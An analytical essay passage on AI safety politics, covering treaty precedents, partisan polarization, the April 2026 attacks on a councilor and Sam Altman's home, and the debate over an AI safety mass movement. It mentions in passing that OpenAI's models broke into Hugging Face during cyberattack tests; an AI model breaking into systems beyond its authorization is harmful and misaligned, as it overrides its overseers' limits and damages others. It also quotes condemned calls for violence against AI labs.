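By 1986 American companies had made progress on safe substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont supported an international limit. It was protecting its image and may also have hoped to sell the substitutes. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had revived public concern, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action. A White House economic study found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs of controls.

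The treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals. Countries had to freeze their consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. They had to freeze their consumption of halons from 1992. Developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals could wait ten more years.

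The limits applied to the total for each group of chemicals. To find that total, a country multiplied the weight of each chemical it used by a score for its estimated power to destroy ozone, then added the results. Suppose that in 1986 a country used 100 tons of CFC-11, with a score of 1.0, and 100 tons of CFC-115, with a score of 0.6. Its starting level was 160, so its limit from 1998 was 80. It could use 80 tons of CFC-11, about 133 tons of CFC-115, or a mixture of the two. Industry could therefore keep the uses that were hardest to replace.

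The protocol also required countries to report their production and trade every year, and to review the controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels. A two-thirds vote, from countries that accounted for at least half of consumption, could tighten the limits for everyone. Partly because the rules could change this way, a treaty that began by halving CFC use became part of a process that cut global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%. That went well beyond the ban on spray cans that environmentalists had asked for.

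### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

Four conditions help explain these results, and nuclear power mostly lacked them.

| Condition | Weapons tests | Ozone | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Strontium-90 in teeth | Ozone loss, from 1985 | Rare accidents | Incidents and dangerous abilities, but not the chance of catastrophe |
| Narrow target | Tests in three environments | Eight chemicals | Whole power plants | Few developers, but models with many uses |
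| Substitute | Underground tests | Other propellants and coolants | Often coal | Depends on the rule |
| Experts draft, public applies pressure | Yes | Yes | Mainly in the reforms after Three Mile Island | Partly |

Two successes can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. The American aerosol ban came before anyone had measured the ozone hole, so a restriction that costs very little may not need such strong evidence.

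**Measurement and verification.** Evaluators can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities or helps with dangerous biology. These tests can reveal an ability before it hurts anyone, whereas studies of baby teeth could detect fallout only after children had absorbed it. But the tests don't give the probability of a catastrophe, and they can miss abilities nobody thought to test for.

Outsiders can also measure a data center's electricity use, which limits how much computing it can do. If its chips perform 3 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, a 100-megawatt site would take about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Someone has to look inside to learn whether the electricity went to a training run or to a month of answering customers' questions, much as it was hard to tell a bomb from an earthquake by seismograph. The METR staff who now work with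 employee-like access at Anthropic are a kind of on-site inspector, but the company admits them voluntarily. An agreement with China would raise Khrushchev's objection again, because inspectors might learn how far ahead or behind a developer was.

Only a few companies train frontier models, just as only five American companies produced CFCs in bulk. But those five made other chemicals too, and CFCs had only a few modest industrial uses, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out. Google could survive without frontier AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not, so they have much more reason to resist a ban than CFC makers like DuPont did.

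**Substitutes.** If customers are paying for capability, the most capable model has no obvious replacement. Some dangerous practices do have substitutes, though. For example, a developer could run cyberattack tests on computers with no internet connection, which might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This would resemble moving nuclear tests underground. It would reduce an immediate danger at a tolerable cost, but developers could go on building more powerful models while the public lost interest.

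Specialists have already drafted detailed rules for frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but public pressure has been strongest on data centers and children's chatbots. Experts also disagree more about AI catastrophe than they did about ozone depletion by 1988, when a NASA panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole.

### How protesting AI differs from protesting nuclear power

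Protesters at Seabrook could occupy the planned reactor site. A frontier model is a file that a company can copy to many buildings, and few people outside the company know which ones. Protesters can picket an office or a data center, but stopping work there may have little effect on the model.

The owners of the Seabrook nuclear plant could not move it to another state after spending billions of dollars on it. An AI company could send a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. It would still need computers at the other end, but renting them could be much faster than building a new data center.

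More than a billion people use AI, many of them for work or school. A household that lost nuclear power could still run its lights on electricity from coal, but someone who lost a chatbot would notice immediately, which makes a general ban on AI harder to win. Users can also put pressure on a company by switching to a competitor, an option most opponents of nuclear power lacked. In the 1970s, regulators required warning labels on CFC sprays before the ban, so shoppers could tell which cans to avoid. Chatbot users would need similarly clear information about which companies test their models properly.

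Finally, AI changes much faster than reactors. Nine years passed between the 1954 hydrogen bomb test and the test-ban treaty, and thirteen between the first ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol. ChatGPT appeared less than four years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A rule reviewed every four years, as the Montreal Protocol allowed, could have gone without review for that whole period.

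## Party polarization and political violence as costs of a wider fight

The Senate backed both the test-ban treaty and strong action on CFCs by overwhelming majorities. AI safeguards could lose that kind of bipartisan support, because a wide public fight gives party leaders more reason to take opposite sides. A wide fight can also attract people no organization controls. In April 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center, and police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

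### How an issue becomes partisan

In the usual account of how an issue becomes partisan, a president or a few prominent senators first take a position on something most voters have never thought about, and voters who trust them adopt it. The other party's leaders then see an advantage in opposing it. Eventually people judge a proposal by who made it, so a Republican may distrust a safety rule because Democrats wrote it, without looking at what it requires.

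Race is the standard example of an issue that came to divide the parties. Saunders (2026), in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, summarizes Carmines and Stimson's argument that party leaders chose sides on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders, a political scientist, thinks that many voters also moved to the party that already matched their views as the parties became easier to tell apart. If leaders drive the process, one president's change of mind could make AI safety a Republican cause. If voters sort themselves, the result depends more on what they already think about regulation and technology, and leaders have less influence over it.

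YouGov (2026) polled Americans in early March, soon after the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. Democrats thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, by 64% to 10%, while Republicans disagreed, by 47% to 24%. Voters seem to have followed their party leaders, since few people can have had a firm opinion on this a few months earlier. But Republicans may have been more willing to trust the military all along, and without a poll from before the dispute, the result fits both explanations.

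### What divided state legislators on early AI laws

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI policy before the parties had settled positions on it. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices, about 2%, answered. Respondents came from 44 states and were fairly representative of state legislators, except that 65% were Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

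The parties agreed about the problem but disagreed about remedies. Two-thirds of the respondents wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred a softer approach. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

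The researchers then traced how three states passed AI laws:

| Measure | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened up software that predicts defendants' behavior before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required applicants' consent before AI reviewed their video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
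| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their AI for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new facial recognition for police and schools | Some Republicans in favor |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of a partisan split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which established policy area the issue falls into.

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias to fix, so the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued only for letting people see inside the "black box." In Illinois, almost nobody objected to asking applicants for consent, but when the policy tool changed to a reporting duty, some Republicans thought it would burden small businesses.

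In Colorado, it mattered who took part in the debate. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The facial recognition bill was stricter but attracted more Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Because it covered schools as well as police, the debate didn't become the usual one about crime.

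Frontier AI rules could set off all four triggers. Licensing is the kind of formal regulation that most Republicans in the survey disliked. Many of the newcomers, such as unions and climate groups, usually work with Democrats. A bill that combines model safety with jobs and electricity prices also invites a familiar argument about the size of government. But newcomers can also bring in Republicans. The Idaho bill's most effective backer was a trade group for bail insurers, who would lose business if courts used software to release more defendants before trial. Tennessee's musicians may have similarly helped bring in Senator Marsha Blackburn.

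Safety advocates face a tradeoff between bipartisan support and strong rules, because the measures that kept both parties together were mostly weak. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus," in which Democrats saw the measures as a first step toward stricter rules and Republicans saw them as a way to avoid stricter rules.

The study is a limited guide to frontier AI because it covers only bills that passed before ChatGPT's release, none of which dealt with catastrophic risk.

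### How far apart the parties were in 2026

Democratic and Republican voters still agreed on most general statements about AI safety. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2025) found the two parties equally worried about AI in daily life.

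Republicans and Democrats were further apart when a question mentioned a government, a company or a politician. A separate Pew Research Center survey asked people whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the country should coordinate its AI rules with other countries. A survey covered by The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump.

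| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release (Tech.co) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, March 2025) | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Coordinate rules with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
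| Let AI companies restrict military use (YouGov, March 2026) | 64% | 24% | 40 |
| Harris would have done better than Trump (The Brighter Side of News) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The last question mostly measures loyalty to a candidate, and even there the gap was about ten points smaller than on immigration or the economy.

The result on trust is more of a problem for advocates. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively more than Republicans do, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The most likely reason is that Trump now runs the government. If so, roughly half the country will distrust any federal licensing agency at any given time, and which half will depend on the president's party.

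Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their feelings about AI. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of it, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, so the divide isn't due to Democrats avoiding the technology.

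Still, more Republican voters wanted AI regulation than opposed it in an April survey, even at the risk of losing the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

### Divisions inside each party

Officials disagree about AI more than voters do, but much of their disagreement is within the parties. Saunders divides politicians and their allies into four groups. Among Republicans, David Sacks, JD Vance and Marc Andreessen favor AI, while Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Blackburn are hostile or suspicious. Among Democrats, the skeptics include Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and several unions, and the supporters include the investor Reid Hoffman and Representative Ritchie Torres. Saunders thinks the Republican supporters have had more influence because they share donors and direct access to the White House. Skeptics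 in both parties often blame the same companies but want different remedies.

The map is less useful for predicting votes on frontier safeguards. Saunders places Alex Bores and Governor Gavin Newsom among the pro-AI Democrats, though Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act and Newsom signed SB 53. A politician can like the technology and still want binding rules for its most dangerous forms. Sanders and Hawley both called for data-center moratoriums in 2026, but they would probably disagree about much of what should come next.

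The Democrats' victory in November matters mainly because it changes who schedules hearings and brings bills to the floor from January 2027. It didn't settle the party's argument over whether to compromise on preemption or hold out for something tougher.

### What one party's full support would be worth

Suppose Democrats hold 52 Senate seats, and safety advocates have to choose between two bills. One sets modest audit requirements and has the support of 42 Democrats and 20 Republicans. The other creates a licensing system and has the support of all 52 Democrats but no Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so only the first could pass. Even without a filibuster, the second would need 67 votes to survive a veto by Trump. A treaty on frontier AI would also need two-thirds of the Senate, and the parties' voters already disagree about coordinating with other countries.

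Losing Republicans would hurt advocates much less in California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office. It might also hurt them little when they are trying to block a measure in Congress. In July 2025, opponents of the ban on state AI laws needed at least four Republican senators. Once Democrats hold both chambers, they can stop a similar ban on their own if they stay united.

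A clear difference between the parties could even help advocates, because voters who care about AI would have a reason to choose one over the other. But advocates would then need Democrats to win, and to still care about frontier AI after winning on other issues.

I think AI safety becoming a Democratic cause would be a bad trade for advocates who want federal licensing or an international agreement, and a tolerable one for those working mainly in the states. But the wider fight did not cause all of the polarization. Many Republicans already associated AI safety with President Biden when Anton Leicht wrote about the issue in early 2025, before most of the newcomers arrived. Bannon and Hawley have since joined the fight, as has Sanders.

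### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, gunfire woke Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, according to Mirror Indy. Someone had fired 13 shots at the front door and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS." Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that a crowd had booed Gibson days earlier for supporting a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood.

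Judging by the note, the motive was likely opposition to data centers. But police had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported the shooting, so there was no basis for linking it to any group. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, which opposed the project, condemned the shooting and denied involvement. Gibson continued to support the data center, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

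The attack on Altman's home came four days later. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning," which called for killing AI executives and investors.

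If the account of the document is accurate, fear of AI strongly influenced the choice of target. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says his client was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and both explanations could be true. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty.

Police arrested two people on April 12 after a possible gunshot near Sam Altman's home. Some early accounts, including jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), described the incident as a second attack on the home. But the two were charged only with negligent discharge, and OpenAI said the incident had no connection to Altman, according to *Two arrested in possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026).

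### How safety groups responded

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and disclosed what the group knew about the suspect, Moreno-Gama. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events.

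Stop AI, a separate protest group, said the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would. Duffy adds in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Stop AI had removed its co-founders after "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. The evidence shows that the suspect used two groups' open forums, but not that either group encouraged or directed him.

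The groups still had to answer for him. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the attention both received. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible."

Some advocates have used dangerous language. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said a proper reaction would be to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

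PauseAI and Transformer argue that peaceful organizations make violence less likely because they give frightened people something useful to do. Transformer points out that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives, which is some evidence that a mass movement can warn of disaster and stay peaceful. But we can't tell how many attacks organized groups have prevented, or whether their warnings also reach a few people who are already close to violence.

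### Whether extreme acts help or hurt moderates

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Doug McAdam, who studies social movements at Stanford, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible. Experiments offer some support for this, but they also suggest that extreme acts can damage the cause.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read a fixed description of a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, along with a description of a second group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. People supported the moderates more when the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical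 aims alone did not explain the effect.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were less supportive of movements whose members used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In five of the six, people also became less supportive of the cause.

These results are compatible. An extreme act makes the people responsible less popular, and moderates may benefit if the audience sees them as separate. Otherwise they may share the blame.

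Evidence from real events fits this explanation, though less neatly:

- Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization. There was no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could have caused this.
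- Muñoz and Anduiza happened to have a survey underway when riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016. Support for the 15-M movement, which was mostly peaceful, was 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots began.
- Omar Wasow studied the American riots of April 1968, using rainfall to help separate their effects from other causes. Wasow estimated that they moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans.

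The AI case differs from all of these. One man with no organization behind him allegedly attacked Altman's home, and he is accused of trying to kill someone rather than blocking a road. The experiments also measured what people said shortly after reading a description, so they don't show whether a congressional aide would stop meeting with a safety group because a suspect had once posted on its forum.

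Opinion polls show no large effect from the attacks in either direction. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same in September as in March, before the attacks. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, which could have hidden a loss of sympathy for AI's critics. The question was also about AI rather than its critics.

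PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, which makes it harder for the public to tell them apart, and opponents who call every critic a "doomer" add to the confusion. If the experiments are right, safety groups have a practical as well as a moral reason to condemn violence quickly and to be open about any contact they had with the attacker.

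## The arguments for and against a popular AI safety movement

Safety advocates would disagree about building a mass movement even if nobody had attacked Altman's home. Anton Leicht thinks the attempt would squander the advantages advocates already have. Organizers such as Alex McCoy and John Sherman think those advantages have won very little from Washington. By the end of 2026 both sides had some evidence, much of it from a single group, Humans First.

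### Leicht's case against building one

The argument of Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, which appeared in September 2025, rests on four premises:

1. Advocates can't steer a movement once they have started it.
2. Expert credibility is one of their main assets, and a movement's worst moments would damage it.
3. The public already favors regulation, and politicians respect that support because it looks spontaneous.
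4. A movement that donors and strategists build on purpose looks artificial, so politicians would discount the genuine support too.

Leicht concludes that funders and policy groups should stay away from movement-building.

A movement needs a stable demand, but useful demands in AI policy keep changing. A demand to pause AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be unworkable today. Members also need to see progress. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could track their progress through road deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects members to drift toward causes that win support more easily, such as hostility to large companies.

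In August 2026, for example, Leicht told ChinaTalk that people who fear for their jobs want AI agents out of workplaces, and that companies could satisfy them by releasing fewer products while training stronger models for internal use. That would leave the risk of theft or loss of control in place.

PauseAI has a good answer to the worry about drift. Felix de Simone of its American branch says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. A union member who joins has therefore agreed to support a pause in development, whatever their reason for joining. A demand to stop development also goes out of date more slowly than a computing threshold. This answer is less useful to a movement for audits, which would have to leave the details to an agency that could revise them.

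Leicht's premise about expert credibility is weaker than it was in 2023, partly because, as Leicht noted, politicians had stopped seeing the experts as neutral. Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei then used their credibility in public in September 2026, with more visible effect than most private briefings. Leicht could reply that people believed them because they came from inside a leading lab and no protest group had recruited them.

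The argument about artificial support depends on how politicians interpret activism. An official who hears from 5,000 activists treats them as a sign of how many other people agree. They are a much less reliable sign if someone paid to assemble them. Leicht thinks the ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025 partly because its supporters couldn't dismiss the opposition as manufactured. But by that November, before Humans First existed, David Sacks was already blaming public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot, so advocates may face the accusation even if they avoid building a movement.

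### What happened to Humans First

Humans First came close to testing Leicht's predictions. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money. Humans First launched in March with a left coalition led by McCoy, a progressive organizer, and a right coalition led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

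Critics attacked the group's origins and political ties. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described the group as a way for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding, to reach conservatives who distrusted it. The Daily Wire objected to organizers with left-wing pasts, while Spitfire News, criticizing the group from the left, questioned its friendliness toward Senator Marsha Blackburn.

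In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair. McCoy went on to help found Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout. Transformer thinks the criticism played a significant role in the split. Kremer's explanation is that liberals and conservatives wouldn't trust leaders with formal ties to the other side. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded the Center for AI Safety.)

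Leicht was right that opponents would use the funding against such a group and that the group would drift. Kremer turned to data centers, and in October the group published an "America First AI Policy." Its proposals included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

Less evidence supports the more serious prediction, that politicians would start to discount genuine support. Transformer found the accusations mostly on the social network X and in private conversations in Washington, and Kremer was still meeting lawmakers in late July. Rebranding didn't end the attacks, though, and may have made them worse.

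### Welcoming the public or engineering a movement

Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, answered Leicht angrily in the comments on the 2025 essay. He asked how Leicht dared tell people they had no right to an opinion about a danger to their own families, and whether any mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht replied that he had no objection to people getting involved but opposed "building and incubating this popular engagement strategically." He argued that if the public cared as much as Sherman believed, nobody would need to build that engagement.

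This distinction is hard to apply to a real protest. In July 2026 more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a planned data center. One of the co-hosts was Humans First, a group that began with a loan from a safety organization. But the protesters' anger was genuine. Residents had already been organizing against the data center, and hardly any of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew more about Humans First than its name.

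Leicht would instead prefer narrow organizations that each speak for one constituency, as Encode does for young people. Encode also needs funding, since it employs a general counsel. The practical question may be whether a campaign's supporters would stay if they saw its list of donors.

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, urges donors to fund grassroots AI safety groups, which is roughly what Leicht warns against. Gates, who founded one of these groups, argues that they are badly underfunded and that more money would be useful within weeks, because the time left to slow AI down is probably short.

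### The case for organizing

The organizers' shared argument also has four premises:

1. Private persuasion hasn't produced strong binding safeguards.
2. The public will enter the fight whether or not safety advocates invite it.
3. Congress will act eventually, and the groups that have organized by then will shape what it does.
4. Safety advocates can't match the industry's power without allies.

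They conclude that advocates should organize now, alongside people with other complaints.

The first premise is a little too harsh, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed without a mass movement. But both lost important provisions in private negotiation, and President Biden's executive order lasted only 15 months. Many people in the field seem to have changed their minds. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which leaders of safety organizations put advocacy, policy and governance first.

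The best reply is Leicht's argument in *Seductive Salience* that companies now have more reason to compromise, because the alternative is a populist backlash that could produce much worse rules. He would use populism as "a forcing function for pre-political compromise," while keeping policies that need precision out of the public eye. But this only works if companies believe the backlash is coming, so his approach depends on other people doing what he advises against.

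The public may get involved anyway. In April 2026, jasmi.news predicted that most people in AI politics would care mainly about how AI affected their existing beliefs and agendas. Leicht thinks advocates and companies could delay the public's involvement by using political money to steer candidates toward other subjects. He acknowledges that this would delay the public's say, but argues that elected officials deserve a chance to produce something for voters to judge.

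The case for delay weakened that summer and September, when a break-in and a resignation put AI on front pages without a movement causing either. But voters still ranked AI low in October, so Congress may have had more room for quiet work than the headlines suggested.

Senator Sanders provides the best evidence that early organizers shape a movement's demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, belong to a circle that long treated public persuasion as a distraction, but they wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for a general audience. Transformer reports that they met Sanders in February 2026. The following month, his data-center moratorium bill included federal review to protect "the future of humanity." In September, he and Representative Greg Casar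 introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

Leicht concedes that safety advocates made a "real if hard-to-size" contribution to Sanders's position. But he thinks Sanders's wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, and that the moratorium bill is badly designed and has almost no chance of passing. The advocates' influence may also fade as their message spreads. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that Sanders spoke at length about extinction when announcing the bill, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez applied the word "existential" to problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

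Mills reports that PauseAI's November rally drew about 1,000 people, more than the December march in London, which had much broader complaints. The counts are rough, but they suggest that the threat of extinction can bring hundreds of people to a protest, which McCoy denies in arguing that safety advocates need allies. They don't show that such a campaign can persuade a senator, and McCoy's case for allying with unions is much stronger on that point.

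### How far apart the organizers are

Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he wants to approach the subject by "side roads" such as children's safety and data centers. McCoy told Wired in September that dealing with harms such as surveillance doesn't come "at the expense of governing frontier AI capabilities." Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Pull The Plug's campaign page for the December march in London, *Let People Control AI*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not loss of control.

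| Group or people | Main demand in 2026 | Effect on training frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced AI systems | Would stop it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An international halt | Would stop it |
| Irreplaceable | "Freeze AI Now" | Depends on what the freeze covers |
| Humans First, after April | No new data centers, export controls, visa restrictions | Mostly indirect |
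| Pull The Plug | More democratic oversight and regulation | Unclear |

Irreplaceable's walkout combined two different requests. The protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The request for regulation still has to be turned into a law.

### Some groups campaign while others negotiate

A middle position is that campaigners should create pressure while other groups draft laws and negotiate. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, points to the abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament while building popular support. They needed 20 years to end Britain's slave trade, too long for people who expect dangerous AI soon. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, offers a quicker example. It credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with drawing attention to home insulation and thereby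 helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

If campaigners and negotiators are to work in parallel, they need separate reputations, so that a campaigner's worst statement doesn't end a negotiator's meetings. Both groups also need to accept the same minimum demand, or the campaigners will treat a deal as a betrayal. Negotiators have to persuade companies that they will face a worse outcome if talks fail, and that an agreement would make that outcome less likely.

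Suppose a halt would cost a company 100 units and audits would cost it 4. Without an agreement, the company expects a 10% chance of a halt. If accepting audits cuts that chance to 3%, it saves an expected 7 units and should accept. If the campaigners ignore the deal and the chance falls only to 8%, it saves an expected 2 units and should refuse. Negotiators therefore need some influence over the campaigners, but the more they have, the harder it is to keep the two groups' reputations separate.

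Humans First broke down on this point. The Center for AI Safety did research and policy work while a new organization was supposed to mobilize the public, but the loan let critics treat them as one operation. The two halves of Humans First then began to demand different things.

The shared demands that campaigners have tried to write have been too broad to bargain over. PauseAI, performers, teachers and Christian groups all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. It contains 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A company wouldn't know which of them it had to accept to end the campaign against it. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations, divides its work into tasks such as policy coordination and campaign messaging. That should help members coordinate, but it does little to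 keep their reputations separate.

Distrust between campaigners and insiders is another obstacle. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development." Some child-safety organizations quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it.

Common Sense Media's dispute with OpenAI is the clearest AI case in which a threat led to negotiation. The threat succeeded with one organization both filing the ballot initiative and bargaining over it, rather than separate groups taking those roles. Common Sense Media could therefore offer to withdraw its measure, but nobody can call off a national movement.

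The White House Accord is closer to a failure, because safety groups had no recognized part in setting the terms, even though public alarm helped produce concessions. Negotiations over the FRONTIER Act may turn out better, since organized groups have influenced its text while Sanders and others demand much more. There is no sign that the two camps planned this division of roles, and the bill hasn't passed.

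### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Several of these disputes are factual, and evidence could help resolve them. It could show whether companies will accept binding rules in private, whether an organized movement makes politicians discount genuine support, and whether people who join because of concerns about jobs come to care about catastrophe. How much time is left is also a factual question, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

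Other disputes are about what advocates want. A campaign that ends in a blanket ban could be a large loss for advocates who want audits, but those who want development to stop would see it as most of a victory. Leicht describes raising public attention as a bet that makes outcomes more volatile, and accepts that people who think doom is very likely may want to take it.

Suppose quiet negotiation is certain to win audits that remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, while a public fight has a one-in-five chance of winning a halt that removes all of it and otherwise achieves nothing. Suppose also that the halt would do a twentieth as much harm as a catastrophe.

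| Estimated risk | Value of negotiating | Value of a public fight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 5 |

The values are percentages of the harm a catastrophe would do. With these invented numbers, two people who care about the same things should choose different strategies if one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 30%. An apparent dispute over aims can therefore start from a disagreement about the size of the danger. But many people who think the risk is high still hesitate. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

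Sherman thinks people whose lives are at risk are entitled to take part in the decision, whether or not they improve it, so he would still object even if Leicht were right about every consequence. Leicht accepts that the public should have its say, but wants elected officials to have time to work on the problem first.
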